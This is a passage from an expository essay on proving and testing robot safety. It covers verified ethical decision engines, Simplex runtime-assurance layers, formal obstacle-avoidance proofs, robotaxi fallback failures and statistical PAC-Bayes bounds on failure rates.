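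This narrower result holds for both humans, which is surprising because a robot with two people in danger should sometimes have to abandon one it could have reached. The layout keeps the robot from ever facing that choice. The robot can't tell that a human is in danger until she takes a step, and by then it has made its own first move, always to the same far corner. From there, whenever both humans are in danger, the hole blocks its way to the second. The paper calls this an artifact and says the outcome would have been different if the robot had picked at random among equally good squares.

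To get probabilities, they exported the model to a second tool, PRISM. It calculated that the first human never falls and the second falls with probability 0.71875. This is exactly 23/32, a fraction of the kind one would expect when all the chance in a model comes from fair coin tosses. The grid and the physical robots gave very different results:

| | Physical robots, 33 runs | Grid model |
|---|---|---|
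| Neither "human" falls | 9% | 28% |
| One falls | 48% | 72% |
| Both fall | 42% | 0% |

Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the cruder environment. Their robot crosses the grid in a single step, so it cannot lose time by changing course halfway. That kind of dithering explained the 14 runs in which the physical robot saved nobody. The humans on the grid also move more randomly, tossing a coin at every step, whereas the e-pucks drove steadily at the hole and small differences in their timing and direction decided who survived.

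The grid's figures contain no sampling error, unlike figures from 33 runs. But the grid leaves out the physical robot's main way of failing, and its figures are wrong in both directions. They make it look impossible to lose both humans and overstate the chance of losing exactly one. Nobody could have worked out from the grid alone which of its results would hold for real robots.

The group also had to write a new engine, because the original was in Python and AJPF checks Java. The original gave each action a weighted score and chose the one with the highest, whereas the new engine follows a strict order of priorities. The advantage of checking the actual program therefore doesn't extend to the original engine, which ran the e-pucks.

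### Checking the engine with random predictions

The second verification dropped the grid. The group gave the engine four abstract actions, a₁ to a₄, and four possible outcomes: the human falls in the hole, the robot falls in the hole, the human is in a collision, or the robot is in a collision. Each action had a random selection of these outcomes. One action has 16 possible selections, so four actions have 65,536 combinations, and AJPF explored all of them.

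The engine applies its priorities in order. It first keeps only the actions with the least predicted danger to humans, then narrows those to the ones with the least predicted danger to the robot.

Dennis and colleagues proved that if the engine selects a₁ and predicts that a₁ will put the human in the hole, then it predicts the same for a₂, a₃ and a₄. They also proved that if the engine selects an action that it predicts will put the robot in the hole, then it predicts that every alternative would either do the same or put the human in the hole or in a collision. In general, the engine selects a harmful action only when it predicts that the alternatives are no better by its priorities.

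Those priorities can still be wrong. An engine with this order would send the robot into the hole to avoid gently bumping into someone, and the paper concedes that its language cannot express an exception for this case.

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) reports a similar proof for an agent called ETHAN. ETHAN chooses between plans for an unmanned aircraft, each labelled with the principles it would break, such as the rule against colliding with people. Model checking showed that ETHAN picks a plan that breaks a principle only when the other plans are worse. A separate planner draws up the plans, and the proof holds even if that planner is unverified.

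### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem about the engine holds for any predictions, and the group checked it with random ones. It therefore applies in every environment, but it gives little assurance about any particular one, because an engine connected to a useless simulator would satisfy it as well as one connected to a perfect simulator.

Verification would not have saved the robot in the previous section whose tracker misplaced the hole, because perception and simulation come before the part AJPF checked. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator's quality limits the whole system's performance.

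The theorem also covers only one choice at a time. A robot might turn into a narrow service corridor because it predicts that nothing will go wrong there, then meet a hospital bed coming the other way with no room to pass and no time to reverse. Each choice was the best one available when the robot made it, but the turn led to a situation with only bad options. The paper lists this limitation, which arises because the engine simulates a single action and does not check what the robot will be able to do afterwards.

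The theorem also fails to rule out dithering, for the same reason. When two people are heading for the hole and the robot can save only one, every action leaves somebody in the hole, so the robot can head for either person and satisfy the theorem. It can also switch to the other person half a second later and still satisfy it. To catch this, engineers would have to check a property over time, for example that the robot eventually believes somebody is safe. Checking a property of this kind exposed the satellite that tried to go to two places at once, but for a rescue the check requires assumptions about how fast everyone moves.

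### Blame and certification

Fisher and colleagues can argue that regulators and the public care a great deal about a robot's decisions, even though a proof that the robot believed the corridor was clear is of little use to a patient with a broken hip. People who write the safety case for an aircraft usually assume, without further examination, that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe. When a program replaces the pilot, engineers can check whether the program will try to do the same.

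They did this for an unmanned aircraft and three of Britain's Rules of the Air. One rule says that when two aircraft approach head-on and might collide, each must turn right. Using AJPF, they showed that whenever the agent believes something is approaching head-on, it also believes it is heading to the right. Verification can also reveal inconsistencies between the rules.

The reply is a good one for the pilot's judgement, but airlines also test their pilots' eyesight. Fisher and colleagues similarly distinguish whether the system chooses correctly given its beliefs from whether those beliefs are accurate, and their article deals only with the choices. In an unknown environment, most of the danger probably comes from inaccurate beliefs. On the polished floor, for instance, the hospital robot could hurt someone without ever choosing an action it believed to be dangerous.

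We also blame people for what they failed to find out. A driver who reverses without looking does not believe a child is behind the car, but we still hold him responsible, even though he satisfies the weaker formula, □¬B bad. Engineers can rule out such cases by using the stronger requirement, under which the robot may enter a doorway only if it believes the doorway is clear. A robot with no information then has to stop or look again, which will make it slower. The stronger requirement does not help with a glass door that the sensors register as open space, because the robot falsely believes the doorway is clear.

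### Robots with verified decisions since 2025

In *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, Dyoub and Lisi (2025) note that very few machine ethics projects back their claims with a proof of this kind, and they discuss the 2015 verification among the exceptions. Their own method checks a set of ethical rules for gaps, contradictions, circular reasoning and redundancy. A rule set could pass all of these checks and still recommend the wrong action, so passing them is a weaker result than the theorem about the engine.

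AJPF remains in use. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends it for robots in dangerous places, partly because it checks the robot's code before the robot runs it and so doesn't slow the robot down. The paper also suggests translating the verified formulas into ordinary language, so that people with no training in logic can judge whether the engineers proved the right thing.

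Fisher's group mainly wanted to add probability to their proofs. In 2013 they hoped to prove that an agent never chooses an action that it believes is more likely to end badly than the alternatives. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a review, describes a shift in robotics from checking finished controllers to generating them automatically from a specification, with a guaranteed probability of behaving as required. *AS2FM* (2025) describes a method that needs less computation, for robots built on ROS 2, a widely used software framework. It samples runs of a model until there is enough statistical evidence for or against a property, rather than exploring every possible run. In both cases the probabilities describe the model, as the 23/32 did, so someone still has to compare the model with the robot.

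In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) applied this approach to a commercial four-wheeled robot that inspects a nuclear site. The robot's navigation software is unverified, but a small Gwendolen agent monitors it. The agent enforces one requirement, that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. The team verified the agent with AJPF and its connection to the robot with a separate proof tool, then tested the system in simulation and in the laboratory. They recommend the design for bounded, structured environments. Their verification does not cover sensor processing, communication between the robot's software components, or the safety of the system as a whole.

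An order to stop is the right decision, but it has to come early enough. Suppose engineers gave the hospital robot, which travels at 1.2 metres per second and brakes at 0.8 metres per second squared, the same 5-centimetre rule. The agent would order the stop exactly as verified, and the robot would hit the trolley at about 1.17 metres per second. To stop within 5 centimetres, it would have to be travelling slower than about 0.28 metres per second. The agent would pass verification in AJPF at either speed.

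## The case for a small proven safety layer

A verified stop command cannot prevent a collision if the robot is already too close to an obstacle to stop in time. The proof therefore also needs to account for speed, braking and reaction time. Some engineers do this in a small proven layer that can override the main controller. They prove nothing about the main controller itself, which may be a neural network that nobody fully understands.

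The safety layer is a direct challenge to Winfield's conjecture because it works without a rich simulation of the robot and its surroundings. A consequence engine has to predict what a porter will do next, whereas the safety layer needs only an upper limit on her speed. It uses that limit to calculate everywhere she could be by the time the robot has stopped, and the robot keeps clear of that whole area. The area includes anywhere she could reach by turning unexpectedly.

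Much of what makes an environment unknown then looks manageable. The robot can work safely in an unmapped wing as long as its sensors detect the walls in time, and around unpredictable people as long as none of them moves faster than the limit. An environment that violates the designers' assumptions is harder to handle, because the whole guarantee depends on those assumptions.

### A switch and something to switch to

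The standard design is the Simplex architecture, and engineers call the general technique runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes these parts:

- The complex controller proposes actions. Nobody has verified it.
- The monitor watches the machine and the controller for an imminent breach of a safety limit.
- The backup controller, which is the fallback, continuously computes a safe response.
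- The switch passes on either the proposed action or the backup's.

The fallback can be a fixed manoeuvre rather than a stop. Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as a formula. In slightly simpler notation it is:

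action = u_des if φ(x, u_des) ∈ C, and u_b otherwise

Here x is the machine's current state, such as its position and speed, u_des is the action the complex controller outputs, and u_b is the backup's action. φ(x, u_des) is the predicted state one time step later if the machine takes action u_des, and C is the set of safe states.

C has to be much smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A robot 10 centimetres from a wall and moving towards it at 2 metres per second has not hit anything, but it will. So C contains only states from which the backup can keep the robot safe from then on. If the robot starts in C, each proposed action either keeps it there or triggers the backup while the backup still works. This holds at every step, whatever the complex controller proposes.

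After a veto, a Simplex robot goes straight to a fallback that engineers checked beforehand, which avoids the risky second choices of Winfield's design.

Engineers can define C in advance with a formula, or the robot can check whether a state belongs to C by simulating the backup manoeuvre from that state and seeing whether it ends safely. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* also describes a version with an unverified backup controller. The machine simulates this controller during operation and can always return to the latest trajectory that turned out safe. This version is close to a consequence engine, except that it simulates the backup controller instead of 30 candidate actions.

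### How much room a robot needs

Suppose a delivery robot, faster than the one in the earlier corridor, travels at 2 metres per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared and takes up to 0.2 seconds to react. It covers 0.4 metres before the brakes come on and another 1.0 metre while braking, so it needs 1.4 metres and 1.2 seconds to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.92 metres in that time. The robot can therefore carry on only while everyone is more than 3.32 metres away.

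| | Robot's stopping distance | Person's movement meanwhile | Room needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor, adult walking at 1.6 m/s | 1.4 m | 1.92 m | 3.32 m |
| Dry floor, child running at 3 m/s | 1.4 m | 3.6 m | 5.0 m |
| Wet floor (braking 1 m/s²), adult walking | 2.4 m | 3.52 m | 5.92 m |

The original proof no longer applies on the wet floor because one of its assumptions is false there, although the mathematics is correct. If the monitor still uses the dry-floor figure and an adult comes into view at 3.32 metres, the robot is still moving at about 1.2 metres per second when it reaches her.

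Engineers could assume wet-floor braking from the start, but the robot would then need nearly six metres of clear space in every dry corridor. Even if they assume dry-floor braking, the rule is restrictive in a crowd. The robot may travel at only about 0.6 metres per second when someone is 1 metre away, and it may not move when someone is within 32 centimetres.

### What Mitsch and colleagues proved

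Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved that a rule of this kind works for a large class of wheeled robots. They require the distance to every obstacle to be greater than:

v²/2b + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

- v is the robot's speed, b its braking and A its maximum acceleration.
- V is the obstacle's maximum speed.
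- ε is the longest time the robot can take to react.

The term v²/2b is the braking distance, and Vv/b is how far the obstacle can come while the robot brakes. The rest of the formula covers the reaction time, during which the robot may be speeding up and so need more distance to brake. With A set to zero, the formula gives the 3.32 metres of the example. A robot that might be accelerating at 1 metre per second squared when the person appears would need 3.71 metres.

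Their model of the robot and its surroundings is a loop:

1. The obstacle picks any direction and any speed up to V.
2. The robot brakes, stays at rest if it has already stopped, or accelerates along a new curve. It may accelerate only if the distance exceeds the formula.
3. Both move according to the laws of motion for at most ε seconds, and the loop starts again.

The theorem has the form φ → [model]ψ, which means that if the starting conditions φ hold, then ψ is true after every possible run of the model. The main starting condition is that the robot is at rest, and ψ is the condition that if the robot is moving, its distance from the obstacle is greater than zero. The theorem prover KeYmaera checked the proof, which covers physical motion as well as decisions. AJPF checks only the program that makes the decisions.

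The proof depends on finding a condition that every pass through the loop preserves. The condition here is that whenever the robot is moving, its distance from the obstacle exceeds v²/2b + Vv/b, the room it needs if it brakes immediately. Under full braking, this distance shrinks no faster than the room needed, so the condition stays true. Accelerating uses up some of the margin, and the longer formula ensures beforehand that there is enough.

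Because the proof uses letters in place of numbers, it holds for every combination of speed, brakes and delay. Engineers can replace the controller without proving everything again, as long as something checks its choices against the formula. Mitsch and colleagues extended the proofs to cover bounded errors in the sensors and motors. A robot that never moved would satisfy the safety theorem, so they also proved that a robot obeying the rules can still reach its waypoints and get through intersections.

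The proof is general, but it makes the robot more cautious than necessary. To simplify the arithmetic, Mitsch and colleagues compare the formula with the larger of the obstacle's two offsets along the coordinate axes. An obstacle on the diagonal may therefore have to be 41% further away than necessary. The basic rule also ignores which way the robot is heading so, as they point out, a robot with someone close behind it would have to stop even though driving away would be better.

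### Being at rest is a weak promise

The theorem guarantees passive safety, which means that if a collision happens, the robot is at rest. If obstacles never move, this guarantees no collisions. The protection is much weaker around people. Mitsch and colleagues admit that a passively safe robot can "go kamikaze and stop in unsafe places", for example just round a corner where someone is about to run into it.

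They therefore prove a stronger property, passive friendly safety, which also requires the robot to leave other people enough room to stop. This adds V²/(2b_o) + τV to the required distance, where τ is the person's reaction time and b_o is how sharply they can slow down. If the person takes one second to react and slows at 2 metres per second squared, the extra distance is 2.24 metres, which brings the total for the robot in the example to 5.56 metres.

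The stronger guarantee depends on knowing something about people's reflexes. If a patient is looking at his phone and never reacts, he walks into the stationary robot and the theorem still holds. Mitsch and colleagues say that in such a case the obstacle is to blame. Blaming the obstacle may be reasonable when two vehicles meet at a junction, but it is much less reasonable when the obstacle is a confused patient on a ward.

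Passive orientation safety, a further variant, allows for sensors that do not cover every direction. The robot must stay within the region it can observe, and a collision with something that came from outside that region does not count as a failure under the theorem. A child who runs out of a side room may be such a case. The original rule would have required the robot to detect her in time, whereas this one only requires it to drive cautiously. A hospital should ask which of these properties a manufacturer has proved, because a brochure could describe any of them as "provably safe".

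### Checking reality against the proof

A proof of this kind is about a mathematical model, and *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) stresses that the proof covers the physical machine only as far as the model fits. Mitsch and Platzer address this with ModelPlex, which turns the verified model into a monitor that runs on the robot. Like an ordinary Simplex monitor, it checks whether the controller's choices are safe, but it also checks whether the robot and its surroundings are behaving as the model allows.

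The robot measures its state before and after each control cycle, and the monitor checks whether any run of the model leads from the first state to the second. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) starts this condition with ⟨α⟩, which means "there is some run of α", where α is one pass through the control loop. ModelPlex reduces the condition in advance to a formula that the robot can evaluate on its measurements. The reduction comes with a proof, so nobody has to trust that a programmer wrote the right check.

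Suppose the robot is travelling at 2 metres per second on the wet floor and brakes fully. The model predicts that its speed 0.2 seconds later will be 1.6 metres per second, but the robot measures 1.8. Under the model, full braking can't leave the robot moving that fast, so the monitor raises the alarm. It would also raise the alarm if a person moved half a metre in those 0.2 seconds, because the model assumes a person moves at no more than 1.6 metres per second, which is only 32 centimetres in that time.

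The alarm then triggers the fallback, but the robot is already braking and the stop will still be too long. The robot could instead tap its brakes whenever it enters a corridor. If it found that it could brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it could start keeping 5.92 metres away before it met anyone. It would then be measuring its own body and updating its predictions, which is a modest version of what Winfield recommends.

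Sensor error weakens the check. Suppose each speed reading may be wrong by 0.1 metres per second in either direction. Readings of 2.0 and 1.8 could then mean true speeds of 2.1 and 1.7, which is the drop of 0.4 that the model predicts. A monitor that allows for this error will not flag these readings, even though the robot has lost half its braking. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* extends ModelPlex to systems that cannot observe their state exactly, but no method can detect a difference that does not show up in the sensor readings.

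### Gentler corrections and worse disturbances

A Simplex switch is abrupt. The complex controller has complete freedom until the last safe moment, and then the backup takes over completely. Control barrier functions allow a smoother correction. Engineers choose a function h of the robot's state that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety, and they require

dh/dt ≥ −γh

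where γ is a positive constant. The robot may approach the edge, but it has to approach more slowly the closer it gets, so h never becomes negative. At each moment, the filter picks the permitted action closest to what the controller wanted.

For a robot approaching a wall at distance d, with no reaction delay, h can be d − v²/2b, the distance left over after an emergency stop. Some algebra turns the requirement into a limit on acceleration, a ≤ b(γh/v − 1). With the speed and brakes of the example and γ equal to 1 per second, the filter does this:

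| Distance to wall | h | Limit on acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m | May accelerate at up to 2 m/s² |
| 3 m | 2 m | May hold its speed |
| 2 m | 1 m | Must brake at 1 m/s² or more |
| 1 m | 0 m | Must brake fully, at 2 m/s² |

The robot starts slowing down well before it has to, which is more comfortable for people nearby and reduces brake wear. But a suitable h is hard to find for complicated machines. The limit also depends on b, so it is wrong on the wet floor in the same way as before.

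Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the safe set from the dynamics, so nobody has to guess a function. The calculation treats safety as a game against an opponent who controls everything the robot does not, within fixed bounds, and always makes the worst possible move for the robot. It starts from the states in which a crash has happened and works backwards to find every state from which the opponent can force one. All other states are safe, and the solution also gives the robot's best action for avoiding a crash from each of them.

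For the robot and the approaching person, we can work out the boundary by hand. The robot's best escape is to brake fully and the opponent's best move is to walk straight at it, so the boundary lies at v²/2b + Vv/b, the same expression that Mitsch and colleagues' proof preserves. With no reaction delay, this is 2.6 metres. If the opponent can also reduce the braking to as little as 1 metre per second squared, the boundary moves out to 5.2 metres, so the guarantee covers the wet floor but the robot needs twice the room.

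For most robots, the game is too complicated to solve by hand, so a computer solves it on a grid of states. With 100 values for each variable, a grid with two variables has 10,000 points and one with six has a trillion. The method works best for simplified models with few variables. It also assumes engineers know the dynamics and the bounds, although some researchers now apply it inside a robot's learned world model.

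### The self-model inside the safety layer

The monitor uses the braking limit b and the delay ε, which describe the robot's body and controller, to predict where the robot will stop. By the definition used here, these two values are a minimal self-model. The Simplex rule also depends on a self-model, because applying it requires predicting the state that the proposed action leads to. None of these methods simulates the robot in the detail that Winfield had in mind.

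The layer therefore fits Winfield's conjecture only if a couple of stored numbers count as a self-model. If a self-model requires an onboard simulator, the layer is a serious counterexample wherever its bounds hold. An engineer could also do the calculation beforehand, limit the robot to 2 metres per second and set a sensor to trigger the brakes at 3.32 metres. The robot would then store only a distance, and the information about its brakes would be in the engineer's notes.

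This self-model is small, but it has to be right, and the delay is easy to underestimate. The delay has to include the time the perception software takes to recognise that something is there, which may be much longer than one control cycle.

### Standards that follow the same pattern

Safety standards for machines have long relied more on simple protective functions than on clever controllers. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. One of its protective measures for robots that work near people is speed and separation monitoring, which requires the robot to slow down or stop if a person comes too close. The required distance is the sum of how far the person can walk, how far the robot travels before it reacts and how far it travels while stopping, plus allowances for measurement error. The example's walking speed of 1.6 metres per second is a common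 assumption in machine safety.

ASTM F3269, last revised in 2021, applies runtime assurance to aircraft. It describes how a developer can use a monitor and recovery functions to bound the behaviour of a complex function that would be hard to certify by itself.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires an independent body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that relies on machine learning. This gives manufacturers a reason to put learned software in the main controller and keep the safety layer fixed and simple. None of these rules requires a robot to simulate itself.

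### When the fallback causes the harm

All of this depends on the fallback being safe, and for most ground robots the fallback is to stop. The two best-documented failures involved driverless taxis in San Francisco, and they support opposite conclusions.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked but struck and ran over her before stopping. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

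Cruise (2024) filed the resulting investigation with the state regulator, including a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Its fallback for a side impact was to stop in the outermost lane, whereas a correct classification would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error prevented the software from detecting this.

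The car did the additional harm by moving, and staying put would have been much safer. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, blames the idea of a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for the stable stop a car tries to reach when something goes wrong. He says that, despite the name, nobody has to show that the risk is minimal. To pull over safely, a car needs a correct picture of what is around and underneath it, and that picture is least reliable after a crash.

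Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian if it had requested braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. It requested braking 0.25 seconds before the impact. That half-second delay belongs in ε, and a proof that counted only the computer's control cycle would have missed it. The car later stopped dragging her because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which it treated as a fault in its ability to move. Koopman notes that the dragging might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. This crude check on the car's own motion stopped it even though its model of the outside world no longer tracked the pedestrian.

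Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision instead of moving on its own. He suggests that Cruise's designers may have done otherwise because the company had faced heavy criticism for stranded taxis blocking traffic.

Many Waymo taxis in San Francisco were left waiting on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 30% of the city. Waymo programs its taxis to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), but a car sometimes requests confirmation before it proceeds. The company said its cars had handled 7,000 dark signals successfully. At a hearing in March 2026, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, Waymo apologised for the disruption and said a surge in requests for remote assistance had delayed its responses.

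*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that Waymo had 829 cars operating in the area affected by the power cut, and that they stalled for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on, which leaves about 64 in which someone may have had to retrieve it by hand. A stationary taxi held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others got in the way of fire crews. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the phone to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. The agency cautions that its records undercount the incidents and that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

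All of those stalled cars were passively safe because they were at rest. But the specification was too narrow, since it covered collisions with the car and left out what happens to a patient waiting for an ambulance. The proofs also consider only one robot at a time. A single taxi that stops in its lane is a nuisance, but a power cut can trigger the same fallback in hundreds at once. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the possibility that this could also happen in an earthquake, flood or fire.

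Similar cases followed in 2026:

- On 1 March, a Waymo taxi stopped across a road in Austin, Texas, and temporarily blocked emergency crews on their way to a mass shooting, as Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* (2026) reports. A police officer moved it.
- On 31 March, driverless taxis belonging to Baidu's Apollo Go service stalled in the middle of roads in Wuhan, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) says that some stood in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides and passengers inside.
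- China then suspended new permits for highly automated vehicles, as Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports.

On a ring road, stopping can cause a crash, so passive safety is the wrong property to prove there. Passive friendly safety is better because it requires the car to leave following drivers room to stop, but those drivers still have to notice the car and react.

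The obvious fix is a fallback that chooses a good place to stop, but it needs information about lanes, junctions, fire stations and crash victims, so the layer is no longer small. Cruise's car had a fallback of this kind, and an error in its map contributed to the dragging. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing filters mostly check local matters such as collisions and staying on the road. Its own filter also checks whether a command would leave the car able to finish its mission and stay out of restricted regions. A route that an ambulance needs could be one of those regions, but someone has to send the car that information in time. During the power cut, San Francisco's dispatchers sent the companies two messages to avoid the area around an active fire, and a Waymo taxi still blocked a fire crew heading there.

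The problem is easier in a hospital. Managers can mark the fire exits and emergency routes on the robot's map, keep the fleet small, and limit the speed so that 3 metres of clear floor is plenty. If a robot stops in the wrong place, a porter can push it aside. A small proven layer could be enough there, provided someone keeps testing the brakes and the floor.

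## The case for statistical bounds on failure

The proof behind a safety layer depends on limits that engineers specify in advance, such as the lowest grip the floor will have and the highest speed of anyone nearby. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, argue that it is unrealistic to assume a model of every environment a robot might meet, and that requiring an emergency manoeuvre which always succeeds can make the robot extremely cautious. They propose instead that engineers train and test the robot on a sample of environments, then calculate an upper limit on the probability that it will fail in a new environment from the same source.

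The main advantage of a statistical bound is that it covers hazards nobody listed. Suppose a hospital robot meets a polished floor on 2% of its deliveries and hits something every time. The engineers may never have thought about polish, but the chance that 300 randomly chosen deliveries would include no polished floors is only about 0.2%.

### Three hundred clean runs

The simplest bound requires no knowledge of how the robot works. If the robot fails on a fraction p of its runs and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n. So after n runs without a failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 300 runs, that limit is 1%. The 95% means that if the true rate were 1% or more, at most one in twenty 300-run tests would finish without a failure.

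If one run in the test fails, the number of runs needed to support the same 1% limit rises from about 300 to about 473. A 1% failure rate is also not very safe, since a robot that makes 20 deliveries a day would fail about once every five days. To support a limit of one in a million, it would need three million deliveries without a failure, which would take one robot about 400 years at that pace.

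The rule also assumes that the engineers settled on one version of the software before the test. Suppose they give 20 versions of a controller 300 runs each, and every version fails 1% of the time. Each has about a 5% chance of finishing without a failure, so the chance that at least one does is about 63%. If the engineers release that version and quote the 3/n rule, they are relying on a clean record that came from luck. Training is an extreme form of the same problem, because a learning algorithm tries a vast number of versions and keeps whichever did best on the sample.

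Engineers can avoid this by testing the finished robot on fresh environments. With PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), they can instead train on the sample and still get a valid bound from it.

### A penalty for learning from the sample

A policy is a rule that turns sensor readings into actions. Majumdar and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Before they see any data, they choose a prior P₀, which is a probability distribution over policies. With 50 candidates, the prior might give each a probability of 2%.
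2. They draw N environments from the source and give each policy a cost between 0 and 1 in each environment, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.
3. They compute a new distribution P that puts more weight on the policies that did well.
4. The robot picks its policy at random according to P.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of sample,

true cost ≤ training cost + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

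- The true cost is the average over all environments from the source, and the training cost is the average over the N sampled ones.
- KL(P‖P₀), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far P has moved from the prior. It is 0 if P has not moved, and ln 50, or about 3.9, if P puts all its weight on one of 50 equally likely policies.
- δ limits the chance of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the bound is false. Majumdar and colleagues set it at 1%.

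With 1,000 environments, the square-root penalty is 6.6 percentage points if P stays at the prior, and 8.0 if P puts all its weight on one policy out of 50. Choosing the best of 50 therefore adds only 1.4 points. A neural network with thousands of adjustable weights can move much further from its prior, which makes the penalty much larger. The training procedure minimises the sum of the cost and the penalty, so it may reject a policy that did slightly better on the sample but lies further from the prior.

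### Bounds and collisions on the obstacle course

Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot that drove at 2.5 metres per second for five seconds through 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. A depth sensor measured distances along 20 rays, and each of the 50 policies steered by a weighted sum of the inverse distances, so the nearest obstacles had the most influence. The robot used no model of its own body while driving, although the simulator used for training included one.

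The bounds hold with 99% confidence and come from a tighter version of the formula. The true collision rate was then estimated on 100,000 new environments.

| Training environments | Bound on collision rate | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

A hundred times as much data nearly halved the bound but hardly changed the number of collisions. The engineers learned more about the robot from the extra environments, but the robot did not become much safer.

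An ordinary test would have given a slightly tighter bound. If the finished robot had failed in 8.8% of 1,000 new environments, the standard calculation would have given a bound of about 10.9%, compared with 12.1% from PAC-Bayes. But the engineers would have needed 1,000 extra environments, so PAC-Bayes is most useful when environments are scarce.

The bound is looser for more flexible policies. When the robot could adjust ten steering weights freely, 100 environments gave a bound of 22.4%, although the robot collided only 7.5% of the time. For a neural network that controlled how a simulated arm grasped objects, 2,000 training objects gave a bound of 29.4%, and the arm failed on 18% of 1,000 new objects. The same network trained without the penalty failed on about 22%, which suggests that the penalty also reduced overfitting.

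The team also flew a 75-gram drone past real obstacles. Training in 1,000 simulated environments gave an upper bound of 11.4% on its failure rate, and it failed in 2 of 20 flights. Those flights are too few to confirm the bound, because 2 failures in 20 are compatible with a true rate of up to 28%. The theorem also covers only environments from the simulator. The real flights took place inside a net, with a motion-tracking system replacing the depth sensor that the drone lacked. The formula cannot determine whether the reality gap is small enough for the net and the simulator to count as the same source.

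### How tight the bounds are on real robots

Testing on real hardware removes this gap, but Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that real runs use up time, equipment and energy, and often need people to supervise them or reset the scene. Small tests support only weak limits on the failure rate. At 95% confidence, the exact formula behind the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure, and 5.8% after 50. If a robot succeeds in 38 of 50 trials, or 76%, we can conclude with the same confidence only that its true success rate is at least about 64%.

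Many current evaluations use few runs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands, cites a Toyota Research Institute team that uses 50 hardware runs per task under each condition. The review estimates that measuring one success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 runs. Even simulated tests are often small. *RoboLab* (2026) runs each task 10 times, which leaves a margin of 19 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 90%. It recommends at least 100 runs for conclusions about a single task.

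Researchers have found some ways to economise:

- *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, pairing real and simulated trials can save up to a quarter of the hardware trials, but saves nothing if the two sets of results are uncorrelated.
- *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) stops a comparison as soon as the evidence is strong enough, and scores partial progress as well as success. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports a saving of about 45% for a test of this type. The saving applies to deciding which of two robots is better, which is a much easier question than how often either will hurt someone.

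Runs also have to be independent, and a large total may include few that are. In *PAC-DP* (2026), a robot arm trained with a PAC-Bayes method completed all 200 of its real runs. Two hundred independent successes would support an upper limit of about 1.5% on the failure rate. But the runs used only 20 different trajectories, five for each of four tasks, and the arm executed each one ten times without feedback. The repeats show that the arm reproduces a movement reliably, but they provide little evidence about new object positions. Counting trajectories instead of runs raises the limit to 13.9% for the four tasks together and about 45% for any one of them. The paper does not present these runs as a comprehensive benchmark.

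*Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues, 2026) explains why independent observations are rare in robotics. Each movement limits where the robot can be next, so successive observations resemble each other, and wear, changing loads and people alter conditions over time. Three thousand deliveries along one corridor in one month may therefore provide far fewer than 3,000 independent observations of hospital conditions.

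### A margin around each prediction

The bounds described so far apply to whole runs. Conformal prediction instead puts a margin of error around each prediction, such as where a porter will be in half a second.

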